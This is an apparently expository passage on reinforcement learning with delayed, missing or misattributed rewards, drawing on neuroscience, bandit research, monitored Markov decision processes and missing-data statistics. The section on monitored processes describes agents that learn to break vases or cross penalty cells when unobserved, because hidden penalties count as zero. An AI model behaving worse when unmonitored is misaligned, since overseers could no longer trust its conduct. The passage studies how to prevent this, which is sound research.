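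Animals face the same uncertainty when food or water doesn't come. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more strongly when a reward exceeds what the animal expected, and many neuroscientists interpret this activity as a prediction error. Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, compared two tasks. In both, a mouse smelled an odour, and any reward, a drop of liquid, came between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, most often after about 2 seconds. The only difference was that the liquid always came in one task, while the experimenters left it out on 10% of trials in the other.

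When the reward was certain, the neurons responded *less* to later rewards. When it was sometimes missing, they responded *more* to later ones.

The late-or-lost formula explains the difference. Suppose 5% of delivered rewards arrive at the last possible moment. In the certain task, a mouse that has waited until then can be sure the liquid is about to appear, so its arrival is no surprise. In the other task, 4.5% of all trials bring liquid at that moment and 10% bring none, so the chance that it is still coming is only 4.5/14.5, or 31%, and its arrival is a considerable surprise.

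Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, repeated the experiment and found evidence against the idea that late rewards surprise mice simply because they lose track of time. After another odour, any reward always came at 2.8 seconds. The neurons responded less to this reward than to one that came after the same wait following the odour with variable timing. The researchers also temporarily silenced much of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This removed the increasing response in the task with omissions but left the decreasing response in the task where reward was certain. The region therefore seems to help the mouse judge whether a reward is still coming, and not merely how much time has passed.

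These results do not show that mice calculate explicit probabilities. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent neural networks to predict reward in the same two tasks. Such networks carry information forward from one moment to the next. Their prediction errors reproduced both patterns, although nobody had programmed the networks to account for omitted rewards. An artificial agent may likewise learn to tell late rewards from lost ones through ordinary training, as long as the delays and the rate of loss stay the same.

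Researchers have recently challenged the interpretation of dopamine. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, varied how well a cue predicted reward. A commentary on this study, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine responses do track prediction errors based on the animal's beliefs about the task.

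### When "not yet" and "no" look alike

The formula above assumes that a reward was due. An online shop cannot assume this, because a shopper who decides not to buy sends no message. If 1% of people buy, the chance that a particular person won't is already 99% before the shop starts waiting, and silence can only push it closer to 100%. The shop learns very little from one person's silence, but it can still compare how often people buy after seeing each advertisement.

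In the 2017 bandit model by Vernade and colleagues, each action is the choice of an advertisement, and a purchase gives a reward of 1 after a random delay. An agent that averages only the rewards it has received estimates a value of 1 for every advertisement, because it receives no signal when nobody buys. If it instead counts every missing reward as 0, it underrates the advertisements it showed recently, whose rewards may still arrive.

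Their solution is to divide the number of purchases by a corrected number of displays, in which each display is weighted by the probability that a purchase would have arrived by now. Suppose that 10% of people buy, and that delays are exponential with a mean of 10 steps. The agent showed an advertisement 100 times long ago and another 100 times ten steps ago. It can expect about 10 purchases from the old displays and 6.3 from the recent ones. Dividing 16.3 by 200 gives 8.2%, which is too low. The corrected method counts the recent displays as only 63, and dividing 16.3 by 163 gives the correct 10%. The agent must know the distribution of delays, which must also be the same for every advertisement.

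If the agent can wait indefinitely for purchases, its regret eventually grows at the same logarithmic rate as it would without delays. If the system stops recording purchases after m steps, the problem becomes as hard as one in which every purchase rate is multiplied by τ, the share of purchases that arrive within m steps. When purchases are rare, the agent then needs about 1/τ times as many displays to tell two advertisements apart. With a two-week window that misses 13% of purchases, it would need about 15% more displays.

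*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that does not know the distribution of delays. The agent counts a displayed advertisement as unsuccessful if no purchase follows within m steps, and it ignores any later purchase. Ignoring late purchases lowers every advertisement's apparent success rate by the same factor, so the best advertisement still has the highest rate. The agent also does not need to remember old displays.

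That no longer works if some products sell more slowly than others. Suppose 8% of people who see a sofa advertisement buy the sofa, half of them within the window, while 6% of people who see a cushion advertisement buy the cushion, 90% of them within the window. The apparent rates are 4% for the sofa and 5.4% for the cushion, so the agent wrongly picks the cushion advertisement. Manegueu and colleagues allow for the missing rewards by adding a bonus to each action's estimate. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

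To set the bonus, the agent needs a limit on how common long delays are. Manegueu and colleagues assume that the chance of a delay longer than m steps is at most m^(−α). If α is at least 1/2, the worst-case regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, as it does without delays. If α is below 1/2, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(1−α), and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. With α = 1/4, for example, running 16 times as many rounds multiplies the regret by about 8, instead of 4. They also show that an agent cannot in general learn α as it goes, so someone has to supply it.

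### When bad results arrive first

Sometimes the delay depends on the reward itself. Suppose the robot rings the bell for 100 deliveries and leaves the parcel on the step for another 100. Customers disturbed by the bell complain at once, while satisfied ones take days to respond. When parcels are left on the step, satisfied customers respond at once, while those with damaged parcels discover the damage later.

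| | Ringing the bell | Leaving it on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Customers truly satisfied | 80 | 60 |
| Scores of 1 received so far | 20 | 60 |
| Scores of 0 received so far | 20 | 10 |
| Scores still missing | 60 | 30 |
| Average of the scores received | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Average if every missing score is 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average if every missing score is 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The wrong action looks much better on the scores received. More deliveries would not help if the robot always judged each one the same evening.

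Lancewicki and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses the last two rows. It counts missing rewards as 0 to get a lower limit for each action and as 1 to get an upper limit, then widens both limits to allow for chance. The agent tries the remaining actions in turn and drops one only when its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. Here the ranges 0.20–0.80 and 0.60–0.90 overlap, so the robot keeps trying both. Once all the scores are in, the ranges narrow toward 0.80 and 0.60. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) connects this method to bounds that Manski published in 1989 for data with missing outcomes.

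This caution helped in one simulation, where an agent chose among three actions for 60,000 rounds. Reports of the best action's successes arrived 5,000 rounds late, as did reports of the other two actions' failures. A standard algorithm that permanently drops actions once they look clearly worse dropped the best one. Another standard algorithm, UCB, always picks the action with the highest plausible average. It favoured the wrong actions early on and still had more regret than the cautious algorithm at the end.

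But no algorithm can avoid the wait. Lancewicki and colleagues construct two worlds with different best actions, in which the rewards that would distinguish them are delayed. The immediate rewards look the same in both worlds, so the agent can only guess until the slow ones arrive. The difficulty is greater in *linear* bandits, where the agent describes actions by shared features and uses the results of one to predict another. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) reports that, in this setting, when delays depend on the loss, they limit what the agent can learn from partial feedback in a way that independent delays do not.

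A link between delay and reward can also be useful if the agent knows what it is. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the delay is itself the payoff. Suppose an agent sends data over three routes that take 5, 50 and 100 steps, and wants the fastest. After 5 steps the data has arrived by one route, so the agent knows that the other two are slower. Now suppose that three web pages hold readers for 5, 50 and 100 steps, and the agent wants the one that holds them longest. It cannot tell the best two apart until step 50. Before a reward arrives, the agent knows only that the delay is longer than the time elapsed, which helps more in the search for a short delay than for a long one. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) extends the idea to choices that depend on context, and says that delays linked to the payoff have received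 far less attention than independent ones.

### How long to wait

These results lead to different waiting times, because they answer different questions. The table applies them to the two delay distributions used above.

| Purpose | Wait until | Exponential, mean 10 | S(t) = 10/(10 + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare actions when delay is unrelated to reward | half of the rewards have arrived | 7 steps | 10 steps |
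| Choose a cut-off knowing only the mean delay | twice the mean has passed | 20 steps | no finite mean |
| Compare actions that differ by 0.2 when delay may depend on reward | 95% of the rewards have arrived | 30 steps | 190 steps |
| Be 95% sure that one missing reward is lost, with q = 0.1 | S(t) has fallen to about 0.006 | 51 steps | 1,700 steps |

The first rule is that an agent can learn from the rewards it receives if the others are missing for reasons unrelated to their value. It comes from a bound that Lancewicki and colleagues prove for delays that don't depend on the reward. Up to constant factors, the regret is at most the regret without delays divided by p, plus the time within which a share p of the rewards arrives. The bound holds for every p, so the agent doesn't need to choose one. Setting p to one half shows that a few extremely late rewards do little harm.

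In a 2018 paper, Vernade and colleagues suggest a cut-off of twice the mean delay. At least half of the rewards must arrive by then, because if more than half took longer, the mean would be higher than it is. A longer cut-off catches more rewards but uses more memory and increases the regret bound.

A longer cut-off can capture much more information about the eventual reward, though predictions may improve only slightly. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measures this on about 16 million advertising clicks from Criteo. The data a shop could observe within 12 hours contained roughly 45% of the information about which clicks would lead to a purchase, compared with 98% within 30 days. But a simple classifier trained on the short window ranked a buyer above a non-buyer only about two percentage points less often. A shop may accept that loss to learn a month sooner.

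The third rule is stricter because an action's missing rewards could all be high or all be low. If two actions differ by 0.2 and each still lacks 5% of its rewards, the missing rewards could shift the comparison by at most 0.1, which leaves 0.1 to allow for chance. In general, the bound for reward-dependent delays involves the time it takes for the fraction of rewards still missing to fall to a quarter of the true difference, so smaller differences require longer waits.

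The agent can keep acting while it waits, but it should spread its choices. With a fixed delay of d steps and K actions, UCB may keep choosing each action that looks best for a full delay before results correct its estimate, which can add regret on the order of K × d. Trying the remaining actions in turn adds regret on the order of d, because results for all of them arrive together. In simulations with 20 actions, this approach outperformed UCB once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

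Developers who cannot wait for a delayed reward often train on a faster substitute, such as clicks instead of purchases. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), which draws on a push-notification system, warns that tests on a fixed batch of old data are unreliable for choosing the substitute, partly because they do not show how a bandit will behave when it chooses and learns live.

All the waiting times in the table except the last assume that every reward eventually arrives. If 10% are lost, as in the late-or-lost example, the share that has arrived will never reach 95%. A robot comparing two actions that differ by 0.2 then cannot rely on waiting longer, and needs to know something about which rewards go missing.

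## Suppressed rewards: when silence is not zero

If the robot's software records a 0 whenever the app loses a score, the robot learns to avoid actions whose successes often go unreported, much as the shop's agent wrongly rejected the sofa advertisement. Suppose handing parcels to a building's concierge satisfies 90% of customers, but the app loses half of their scores. Using the concierge then averages 0.45. Leaving parcels on the step satisfies only 60% of customers, but averages 0.60 because every score arrives.

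A 0 filled in for a missing reward discourages an action only if the action usually earns more than 0. If the action is bad and usually earns a negative reward, the 0 makes it look harmless. An agent that loses 10 points for breaking a vase, but gets a 0 when nobody is watching, learns that there is no penalty for breaking vases unobserved.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent distinguish a hidden reward from a reward of zero. The *environment* is an ordinary Markov decision process that generates a reward at every step. The *monitor* is a second process, with its own states and actions, that determines what the agent sees of that reward. At each step the agent observes either a number or the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable". The monitor can also have its own rewards, such as a negative reward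 for using it. The agent's goal is to maximize the total of both kinds of reward, including those it never sees.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores the agent and then leaves. The agent now observes ⊥ (no visible reward), but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would give the same scores if they were still there. Similarly, a household robot might spill water while its owner is out, and the floor may dry before the owner returns, so the robot never gets even a late penalty. But the environment's reward does not depend on the monitor, so a robot that once lost points for spilling water in front of its owner can conclude that spilling is just as bad when the owner is out.

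Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal earned 1, stepping on a penalty cell earned −10, and each request for monitoring subtracted 0.2 from the reward. The best policy avoids the penalty cells and never requests monitoring, but the agent must first request it for a while to learn where the penalties are.

| How the agent treats ⊥ | What it learns to do |
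|---|---|
| As a reward of 0 | Walks over penalty cells unmonitored, then pays for monitoring to see the reward at the goal |
| Skips the update | Avoids penalty cells but pays for monitoring at every step |
| Uses the average reward seen earlier for the same state and action | Avoids penalty cells and never pays for monitoring |

The agent that skipped updates never learned what happens without monitoring, because it discarded all unmonitored steps. The last agent used a *reward model*, here a table of average observed rewards. It was also the only one to succeed on a harder grid, where a button switched monitoring on and off. Two other agents, which kept separate value estimates for the task and for the penalty for monitoring, solved the grid above but failed on the harder one. One of them never switched the monitor off, because pressing the button did not bring it closer to the goal.

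### Solvable and hopeless problems

As with the mirror-image worlds of the corrupt reward model, several reward functions may fit everything an agent could ever observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use this ambiguity to classify monitored problems. A problem is *solvable* if some policy is best under all of those reward functions, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if every policy is best under at least one of them. A monitor that always returns ⊥ makes a problem hopeless.

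An agent can still learn something in many unsolvable problems. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, moving up leads to gold, moving right leads to a snake, and moving left leads to something the agent will never observe, which could be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent cannot find out whether left is better than up, but it can learn not to go right.

For such cases, Kazemipour and colleagues seek the policy that would be best if every reward that can never be observed had the lowest possible value. The agent therefore takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left. Like the filled-in zeros, this rule leads the agent to avoid what it could not see, but only after it has repeatedly tried to observe the reward.

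Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent with a reward model can learn the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions and three conditions hold. The agent must be able to return to every state. It must be able to observe the reward for every action in every environment state under at least some monitoring conditions. Finally, the monitor must be *truthful*, meaning it returns either the true reward or ⊥.

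### Exploring in order to see rewards

Even in a solvable problem, the agent must go where it can see rewards. Many algorithms explore through optimism, assuming that an untried action is excellent until its results show otherwise. This fails when the agent cannot see the results. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent and a large coin further away. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it sees no reward, it keeps its assumption and makes the same choice every time.

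Their algorithm separates exploration from the value estimates. It finds the state-action pair that the agent has tried least often, where states and actions include the monitor's. It then divides the logarithm of the number of steps so far by the number of times the agent has tried that pair. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value estimate. The agent learns to reach the pair from a separate, always observable signal that equals 1 when it gets there and 0 otherwise.

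The researchers compared this method with five others, using several small environments and five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half of the time, and another showed rewards only after the agent had completed a correct sequence of actions, at a penalty. This method was the only one that found the best policy in most runs for every environment and monitor. Pure optimism worked best when the agent could see every reward and its actions had predictable results, but hiding some rewards at random was enough to make it fail.

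That algorithm has no plan for rewards that never become observable. The one that Kazemipour and colleagues published in 2025 alternates between two kinds of episode. In an *observe* episode, the agent tries to see rewards that it has never seen. If it has tried an action n times without seeing a reward, it assumes that the chance of seeing one on the next attempt is at most

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With β = 3, this upper limit is 26% after 10 failed attempts and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest. In an *optimize* episode, the agent gives every reward it has still not seen the lowest possible value and follows the policy that then looks best. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only logarithmically with the total.

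This algorithm did better than the 2024 one on 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well on the other five. On a grid with permanently hidden penalties of −10, it learned to avoid the hidden cells. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guess about their value. The new algorithm also succeeded when the monitor, once on, showed only 5% of rewards, although learning took much longer. An agent built with knowledge of how this monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps.

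Learning is slower when rewards are rarely visible. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of poor decisions has an upper limit proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. If a grader looks at 1% of outputs instead of 10%, the limit is ten times as high. They also show, for a simpler bandit problem, that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

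### Guessing rewards where nobody is watching

A neural network can estimate rewards in states it has never seen, which a table of averages cannot do. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that watered plants in a room where only the left half had a monitor. The problem is unsolvable by the definitions above, because no observation can rule out that watering is bad on the right. But a network that learned only from the left half predicted rewards about equally well in both halves, and the robot watered plants properly throughout the room.

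The researchers then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked different in its input.

In a third test, the robot could learn about cacti in the monitored half, but the other half contained new kinds of plant. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, which made the models disagree mostly about unfamiliar plants. The researchers then repeatedly drew 10 of the models and improved the policy according to the most pessimistic one. The resulting cautious robot gave about a fifth as much water to the new plant that the ordinary robot had watered most, and slightly more to familiar plants. It would also have neglected a new plant that needed water.

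### Three reasons for a gap

A table of average rewards is accurate only if the chance that the monitor hides a reward does not depend on the reward's value. The proof by Parisi and colleagues relies on this, although their three conditions do not require it. A monitor that hid half of the 1s and none of the 0s would still be truthful and let the agent see some rewards for every action, but the averages would be too low, however long the agent explored.

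| Reason | Example | Typical trace in the log | Average of the reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The app drops one score in five at random | About the same share of gaps for every action, grader and hour | Unbiased |
| Situation | Fewer customers send scores at night | More gaps for some actions, graders or hours | Biased overall, but unbiased within each situation |
| Value | Satisfied customers often don't bother to score | A different mix of scores from the one that other evidence predicts | Biased even within each situation |

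Statisticians call these cases "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random". The second term is misleading. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) explains that Donald Rubin introduced it in 1976 for data that are missing for reasons related to variables the researcher has fully observed. Night-time gaps are "missing at random" in this sense if the log contains the hour of every delivery.

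Gaps that depend on the situation are fairly easy to correct. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries by day and 100 by night. By day, 80% succeed and 90% get a score. By night, 50% succeed and 30% get a score. If a score's value doesn't affect whether it goes missing within each period, about 72 of the 90 daytime scores and 15 of the 30 night-time scores are 1s. The average of all the scores is 87/120, or about 0.73, which is too high because daytime deliveries are overrepresented. Averaging each period separately gives 0.80 and 0.50, and since each period had 100 deliveries, the correct overall rate is the mean of the two, 0.65.

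When people or complicated systems report results, whether a result is missing often depends on its value. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, mention patients who skip questionnaires when their symptoms get worse. In their marketing example, the best results are instead the most likely to go missing, because expensive purchases often involve several devices or a manual review, which can break the link to the original advertisement. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (2024) gives the example of income, which people may not want to report if it is very high or very low.

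The traces in the table can mislead. Suppose the app loses half of all successes and no failures, whatever the robot does. An action that succeeds 70% of the time will have gaps in 35% of its records, compared with 25% for an action that succeeds half the time. The gap rate varies with the action only because the action affects the reward. A change in the mix of scores is also ambiguous. If the average falls from 0.70 to 0.54, the app may have started to lose successes, or the robot may have got worse. A rise in gaps on the day of an app update would point to the app, but not show how many of the missing scores were successes.

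### When half of the successes disappear

Take 100 deliveries with a true success rate of 0.7. All 30 failures get reported, but the app loses 35 of the 70 successes. The log contains 35 successes, 30 failures and 35 gaps. The reported scores average 35/65, or 0.54. Filling the gaps with zeros lowers the average to 0.35.

Without assumptions about the missing scores, the log can only place the average score within a range. Counting the missing scores first as 0 and then as 1, as Lancewicki and colleagues did with late rewards, gives *worst-case bounds* of 0.35 and 0.70. For scores between 0 and 1, the width of this range equals the share of missing scores, so more deliveries would not narrow it if the app kept losing scores at the same rate. Here the true average is 0.70, the upper bound, because every missing score was a success.

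Suppose another action succeeds 60% of the time and all its scores arrive. It looks better than the first action, by 0.60 to 0.54, although it is worse. The bounds on the first action's success rate at least prevent this mistake, because 0.60 lies between them and so they leave open which action is better.

### Weighting reports by their chance of arriving

If the robot's developers know how likely each kind of score is to arrive, they can correct the average by *inverse-probability weighting*, a method from a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. They weight each report by 1 divided by its chance of arriving. A success has a 50% chance, so each reported success counts as two deliveries, itself and one that the app lost. A failure always arrives, so it counts as one. The 35 successes then stand for 70 deliveries and the 30 failures for 30, which gives the correct rate of 0.70.

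Suppose the developers wrongly believe that 80% of successes arrive. Each reported success then counts as only 1.25, so the reports stand for 43.75 successes and 30 failures, and the estimated rate is 0.59. The developers can catch this mistake from the log, because the weights add up to about 74 deliveries and the robot made 100, but other wrong guesses would pass this check.

| Assumed chance that a success arrives | Assumed chance that a failure arrives | Successes represented | Failures represented | Estimated success rate |
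|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 100% (true) | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 58% | 75% | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 65% | 65% | 54 | 46 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 60% | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 46% | 35 | 65 | 0.35 |

Every row predicts the same log, with 35 successes, 30 failures and 35 gaps. In the row with 65% twice, the gaps are unrelated to the scores. The developers therefore cannot tell from this log whether successes go missing more often than failures, let alone by how much. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues show more generally, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, that any explanation in which data go missing because of their value has a counterpart in which they do not, and that the two fit the observed data equally well.

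In the day and night example, by contrast, the developers can calculate the chances from the log, because it records the hour of every delivery, whether or not it was scored. Dividing the 72 daytime successes by 0.9 and the 15 night-time ones by 0.3 gives 130 successes in 200 deliveries, or 0.65 again.

Weighting can work for reinforcement learning even when the reward affects whether it goes missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) proves that a weighted estimate of a policy's value approaches the true value as the data grow. However, the weights must be correct. Likewise, *Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Clinical Trials with Missing Covariate and Outcome Data* (2022) explains that a correction for patients' missing results is valid only if the researchers have correctly described how results go missing.

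Even correct weights give an unreliable estimate when successes are rarely reported. If only 2% of successes are reported, each report counts as 50 successes, so a single extra or missing report changes the estimate greatly. If none are reported, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

Developers who can't establish how likely each kind of score is to arrive can still report how the estimate depends on those chances, which statisticians call *sensitivity analysis*. If they assume that neither kind is more than 1.5 times as likely to arrive as the other, the possible success rates run from 0.44 to 0.64, much narrower than the worst-case bounds. But this range excludes the true rate of 0.70, because failures are twice as likely to arrive as successes. Raising the limit to 2 widens the range to 0.37 to 0.70, which just includes the true rate.

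### Evidence from what happens next

A lost reward may leave evidence elsewhere. Wei and colleagues look for it in the agent's next state, which the log usually contains even when the reward is missing. For example, a patient may skip a questionnaire, but the hospital will still have the next set of laboratory results.

In the delivery example, the next state could include whether the customer orders again. Suppose 80% of the customers who reported a success order again (28 of 35), but only 20% of those who reported a failure (6 of 30). If 62 of all 100 customers order again, then 28 of the 35 silent customers must have done so. This is also 80%, the same rate as among customers who reported a success, which suggests that all the silent customers were satisfied. The estimated success rate is therefore 70/100, which is correct, and the developers can calculate it without guessing how often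 successes go unreported.

Wei and colleagues extend this calculation to long sequences of decisions and many possible rewards. They look for a function of the current state, the action and the next state whose average, for each possible reward, equals that reward. They estimate this function from the steps with observed rewards and use it to fill in the missing ones. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* also uses an additional variable, but one that comes between the action and the reward.

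In simulations with between 20% and 80% of rewards missing, the method of Wei and colleagues had the smallest error. Ignoring the missing rewards left an error that more data did not remove, as did a form of inverse weighting designed for a different kind of missing data. Filling the gaps with predictions from a model trained on the observed rewards made the bias worse, although similar reward models had worked well in the monitored grids, where gaps did not depend on the rewards. Wei and colleagues also tested their method on records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. These records had no missing rewards, so the researchers removed some according to value and compared each estimate with the one from the full data. Their method came closest no matter what share of rewards they removed.

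The researchers removed the rewards themselves, so they could make sure that their main assumption held: given the current state, the action and the reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward is reported. Rewards that go missing in practice may violate this assumption. For instance, some satisfied customers may move away after a delivery and neither send a score nor order again. The calculation would then count many of them as dissatisfied, and nobody could detect the mistake from the log.

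## Misdirected rewards: credit given to the wrong thing

A misdirected score, unlike a lost one, appears in the log as an ordinary-looking number, but next to something that didn't earn it. The score may go to the wrong moment, so that a reward for Monday's delivery counts towards Tuesday's. It may go to the wrong agent, such as another robot in the same building. With language models, it may also go to the wrong part of an output, as when a grader that should score only the answer scores the notes the model wrote before it too.

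### Does the action change the reward?

A simple way to check whether an action earns a reward is to compare how often the reward comes with the action and without it. Psychologists call the difference the *contingency*, or ΔP:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose the robot plays a jingle on half of its deliveries. If 80% of customers are satisfied when it plays and 60% when it doesn't, ΔP is 0.2. If 80% are satisfied either way, ΔP is 0 and the jingle should get no credit, even though a reward follows it 80% of the time.

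Animals can develop habits even when their behavior has no effect on the reward. B. F. Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948) describes hungry pigeons in cages where food appeared at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight pigeons developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise around the cage between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when food arrived, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing the next time.

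That explanation may be partly wrong. When John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971, nearly all their birds ended up pecking in the last seconds before the food came, although other behaviour had coincided with food more often early on. Pigeons may peck because they expect food, not because pecking happened to coincide with it.

In an artificial agent, we can calculate the effect of such accidents. Let p be the probability that the policy plays the jingle, and α the step size. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, a reward r after a jingle raises the log-odds of playing it by αr(1 − p), and a reward r after a silent delivery lowers them by αrp. Weighting these two changes by how often each case occurs gives

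average change in log-odds = α × p(1 − p) × ΔP

The average change is therefore 0 when ΔP is 0, as it should be, but a single run can differ from the average. Suppose every customer gives a 1, p is 0.5, and the robot happens to play the jingle on six of its next ten deliveries. With α at 0.1, and p held at 0.5 for simplicity, the six jingles raise the log-odds by 0.3 and the four silent deliveries lower them by 0.2, so the jingle becomes more likely only because the robot played it more often.

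Subtracting the average reward first, as GRPO does, prevents this accident because every reward becomes 1 − 1 = 0. If rewards vary by chance, some coincidental credit remains, but it tends to cancel out over many deliveries.

### Hidden common causes

The contingency can also be misleading in a way that more data won't correct. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied by day and 50% by night, the jingle makes no difference, and the policy plays it mostly by day.

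| | Satisfied with jingle | Satisfied without jingle | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Night | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0 |
| All deliveries | 77 of 100 | 53 of 100 | 0.24 |

The time of day affects both whether the jingle plays and the reward, so the jingle appears to help. If the log contains the hour, developers can compare day with day and night with night. If the policy responds to something the log leaves out, such as whether the camera shows a light in the window, they have only the bottom row of the table. A hidden cause can also make a useful jingle look harmful, for example when the jingle is played mostly at night.

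Randomising the action removes the problem. If the robot tosses a coin before each delivery, about half of the day deliveries and half of the night deliveries get the jingle, and 65% of customers are satisfied whether or not they hear it. Randomising also balances causes that nobody has thought of, but half of the customers get whichever option is worse.

Agents that explore choose partly at random. If developers record the probability of each choice, they can apply the same inverse-probability weighting to choices that corrects for missing scores. In the example, the policy had a 90% chance of playing the jingle by day and a 10% chance by night, so the weighted counts are 72/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 130 out of 200 with the jingle and 8/0.1 + 45/0.9 = 130 out of 200 without it. The method fails if the policy never plays the jingle at night.

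Even a perfect experiment shows only that an action causes the *observed* reward. If the jingle triggers a bug that makes the app record a 1, the randomised test will find a large contingency even though the jingle deserves no credit.

### Rewards from the wrong moment

Randomising does not help if the learning process matches rewards to the wrong steps. If every score arrives one delivery late, even a randomised action appears to have a contingency of 0. Developers can correct a constant delay by shifting the scores back, but not if delays vary and several rewards arrive as a single sum.

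*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) studies a bandit problem in which feedback is *anonymous*, meaning that the agent receives a number without learning which action earned it. The paper's example is a medicine whose benefits appear gradually and differ between patients. Each action earns a total reward between 0 and 1, which may be spread in any pattern over at most d steps, starting with the step of the action itself. At each step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards due from its recent actions.

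The remedy is to repeat one action k times in a block and credit it with every reward that arrives during the block. Mistakes then occur only at the edges, because the first few steps include rewards left over from the previous action and some rewards from the last few steps arrive after the block ends. Garg and Akash pair each missing amount with an extra one. There are at most d pairs, and the two amounts in a pair differ by at most 1, so the block's average reward is off by at most d/k.

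In this example, action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0. Every reward arrives one step late, so d is 2. In the table, the agent alternates between blocks of A and blocks of B.

| Block length k | Estimate for A (truly 1) | Estimate for B (truly 0) | Limit on the error, d/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An agent that switches at every step gives B all the credit for A's rewards. Only longer blocks reduce the error. Running more blocks of ten would leave the estimates at 0.90 and 0.10, because each new block has the same two edges.

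Long blocks commit the agent to poor actions for longer. Garg and Akash's first algorithm uses blocks whose length grows as √(T/log T), where T is the total number of steps. With K actions, its regret due to delay grows at most as Kd√(T/log T). Their second algorithm starts with shorter blocks, lengthens them as it needs finer comparisons, and drops actions that look clearly worse. Its regret due to delay grows at most as Kd log T. With ten actions, d = 5 and a million steps, the bounds are about 13,000 for the first algorithm and 700 for the second, before constant factors.

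The agent must know d to choose its blocks well. It must also be able to repeat an action without changing its situation. This is possible when choosing between advertisements, but not in chess, where each move changes the position.

### Rewards for another agent's work

Suppose one robot satisfies 90% of its customers and another satisfies 50%, and they make equally many deliveries. If the app swaps the robots' names on 20% of the scores, the better robot averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and the other averages 0.58. The building's average is still 0.70, so checking it would not reveal the error. In general, swapping a share s of the scores multiplies the gap between the robots by 1 − 2s. The robots tie when the app swaps half of the scores, and the ranking reverses when it swaps more.

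The building's manager could test for this by sending out only one robot on some days. Any score the app records for the other robot on those days must be misdirected.

Agents that work as a team often receive one shared reward, which credits each of them with the others' work. Suppose two agents write a program together, and it passes its tests 80% of the time whether or not the second agent contributes. The second agent's contingency is 0, but it still receives a reward whenever the program passes. Researchers in multi-agent learning can instead give each agent a *difference reward*, which is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution. They have to simulate the score without the agent or measure it by leaving the agent out in randomly chosen runs.

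Rewards can also blame the environment for something the agent's own software did. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Fly That Stopped*, describes a program that looks for security weaknesses in websites by choosing which tool to run on which address. To avoid overloading the site, the program's rate limiter held back some requests and answered them itself with error 503, the standard code for an unavailable service. The software that calculated the reward could not distinguish these responses from a failure of the site. A learner trained on those rewards would come to avoid parts of the site because its own limiter had held back requests to them.

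The intended solution was to label such responses as throttled and treat them as neutral, so that the site isn't penalized for outcomes nobody can attribute to it. However, the version Moutesidis used in the main experiments did not pass the label to the component that chose actions. The exported data contain no throttled requests, but Moutesidis doesn't treat that as proof that the whole system was immune.

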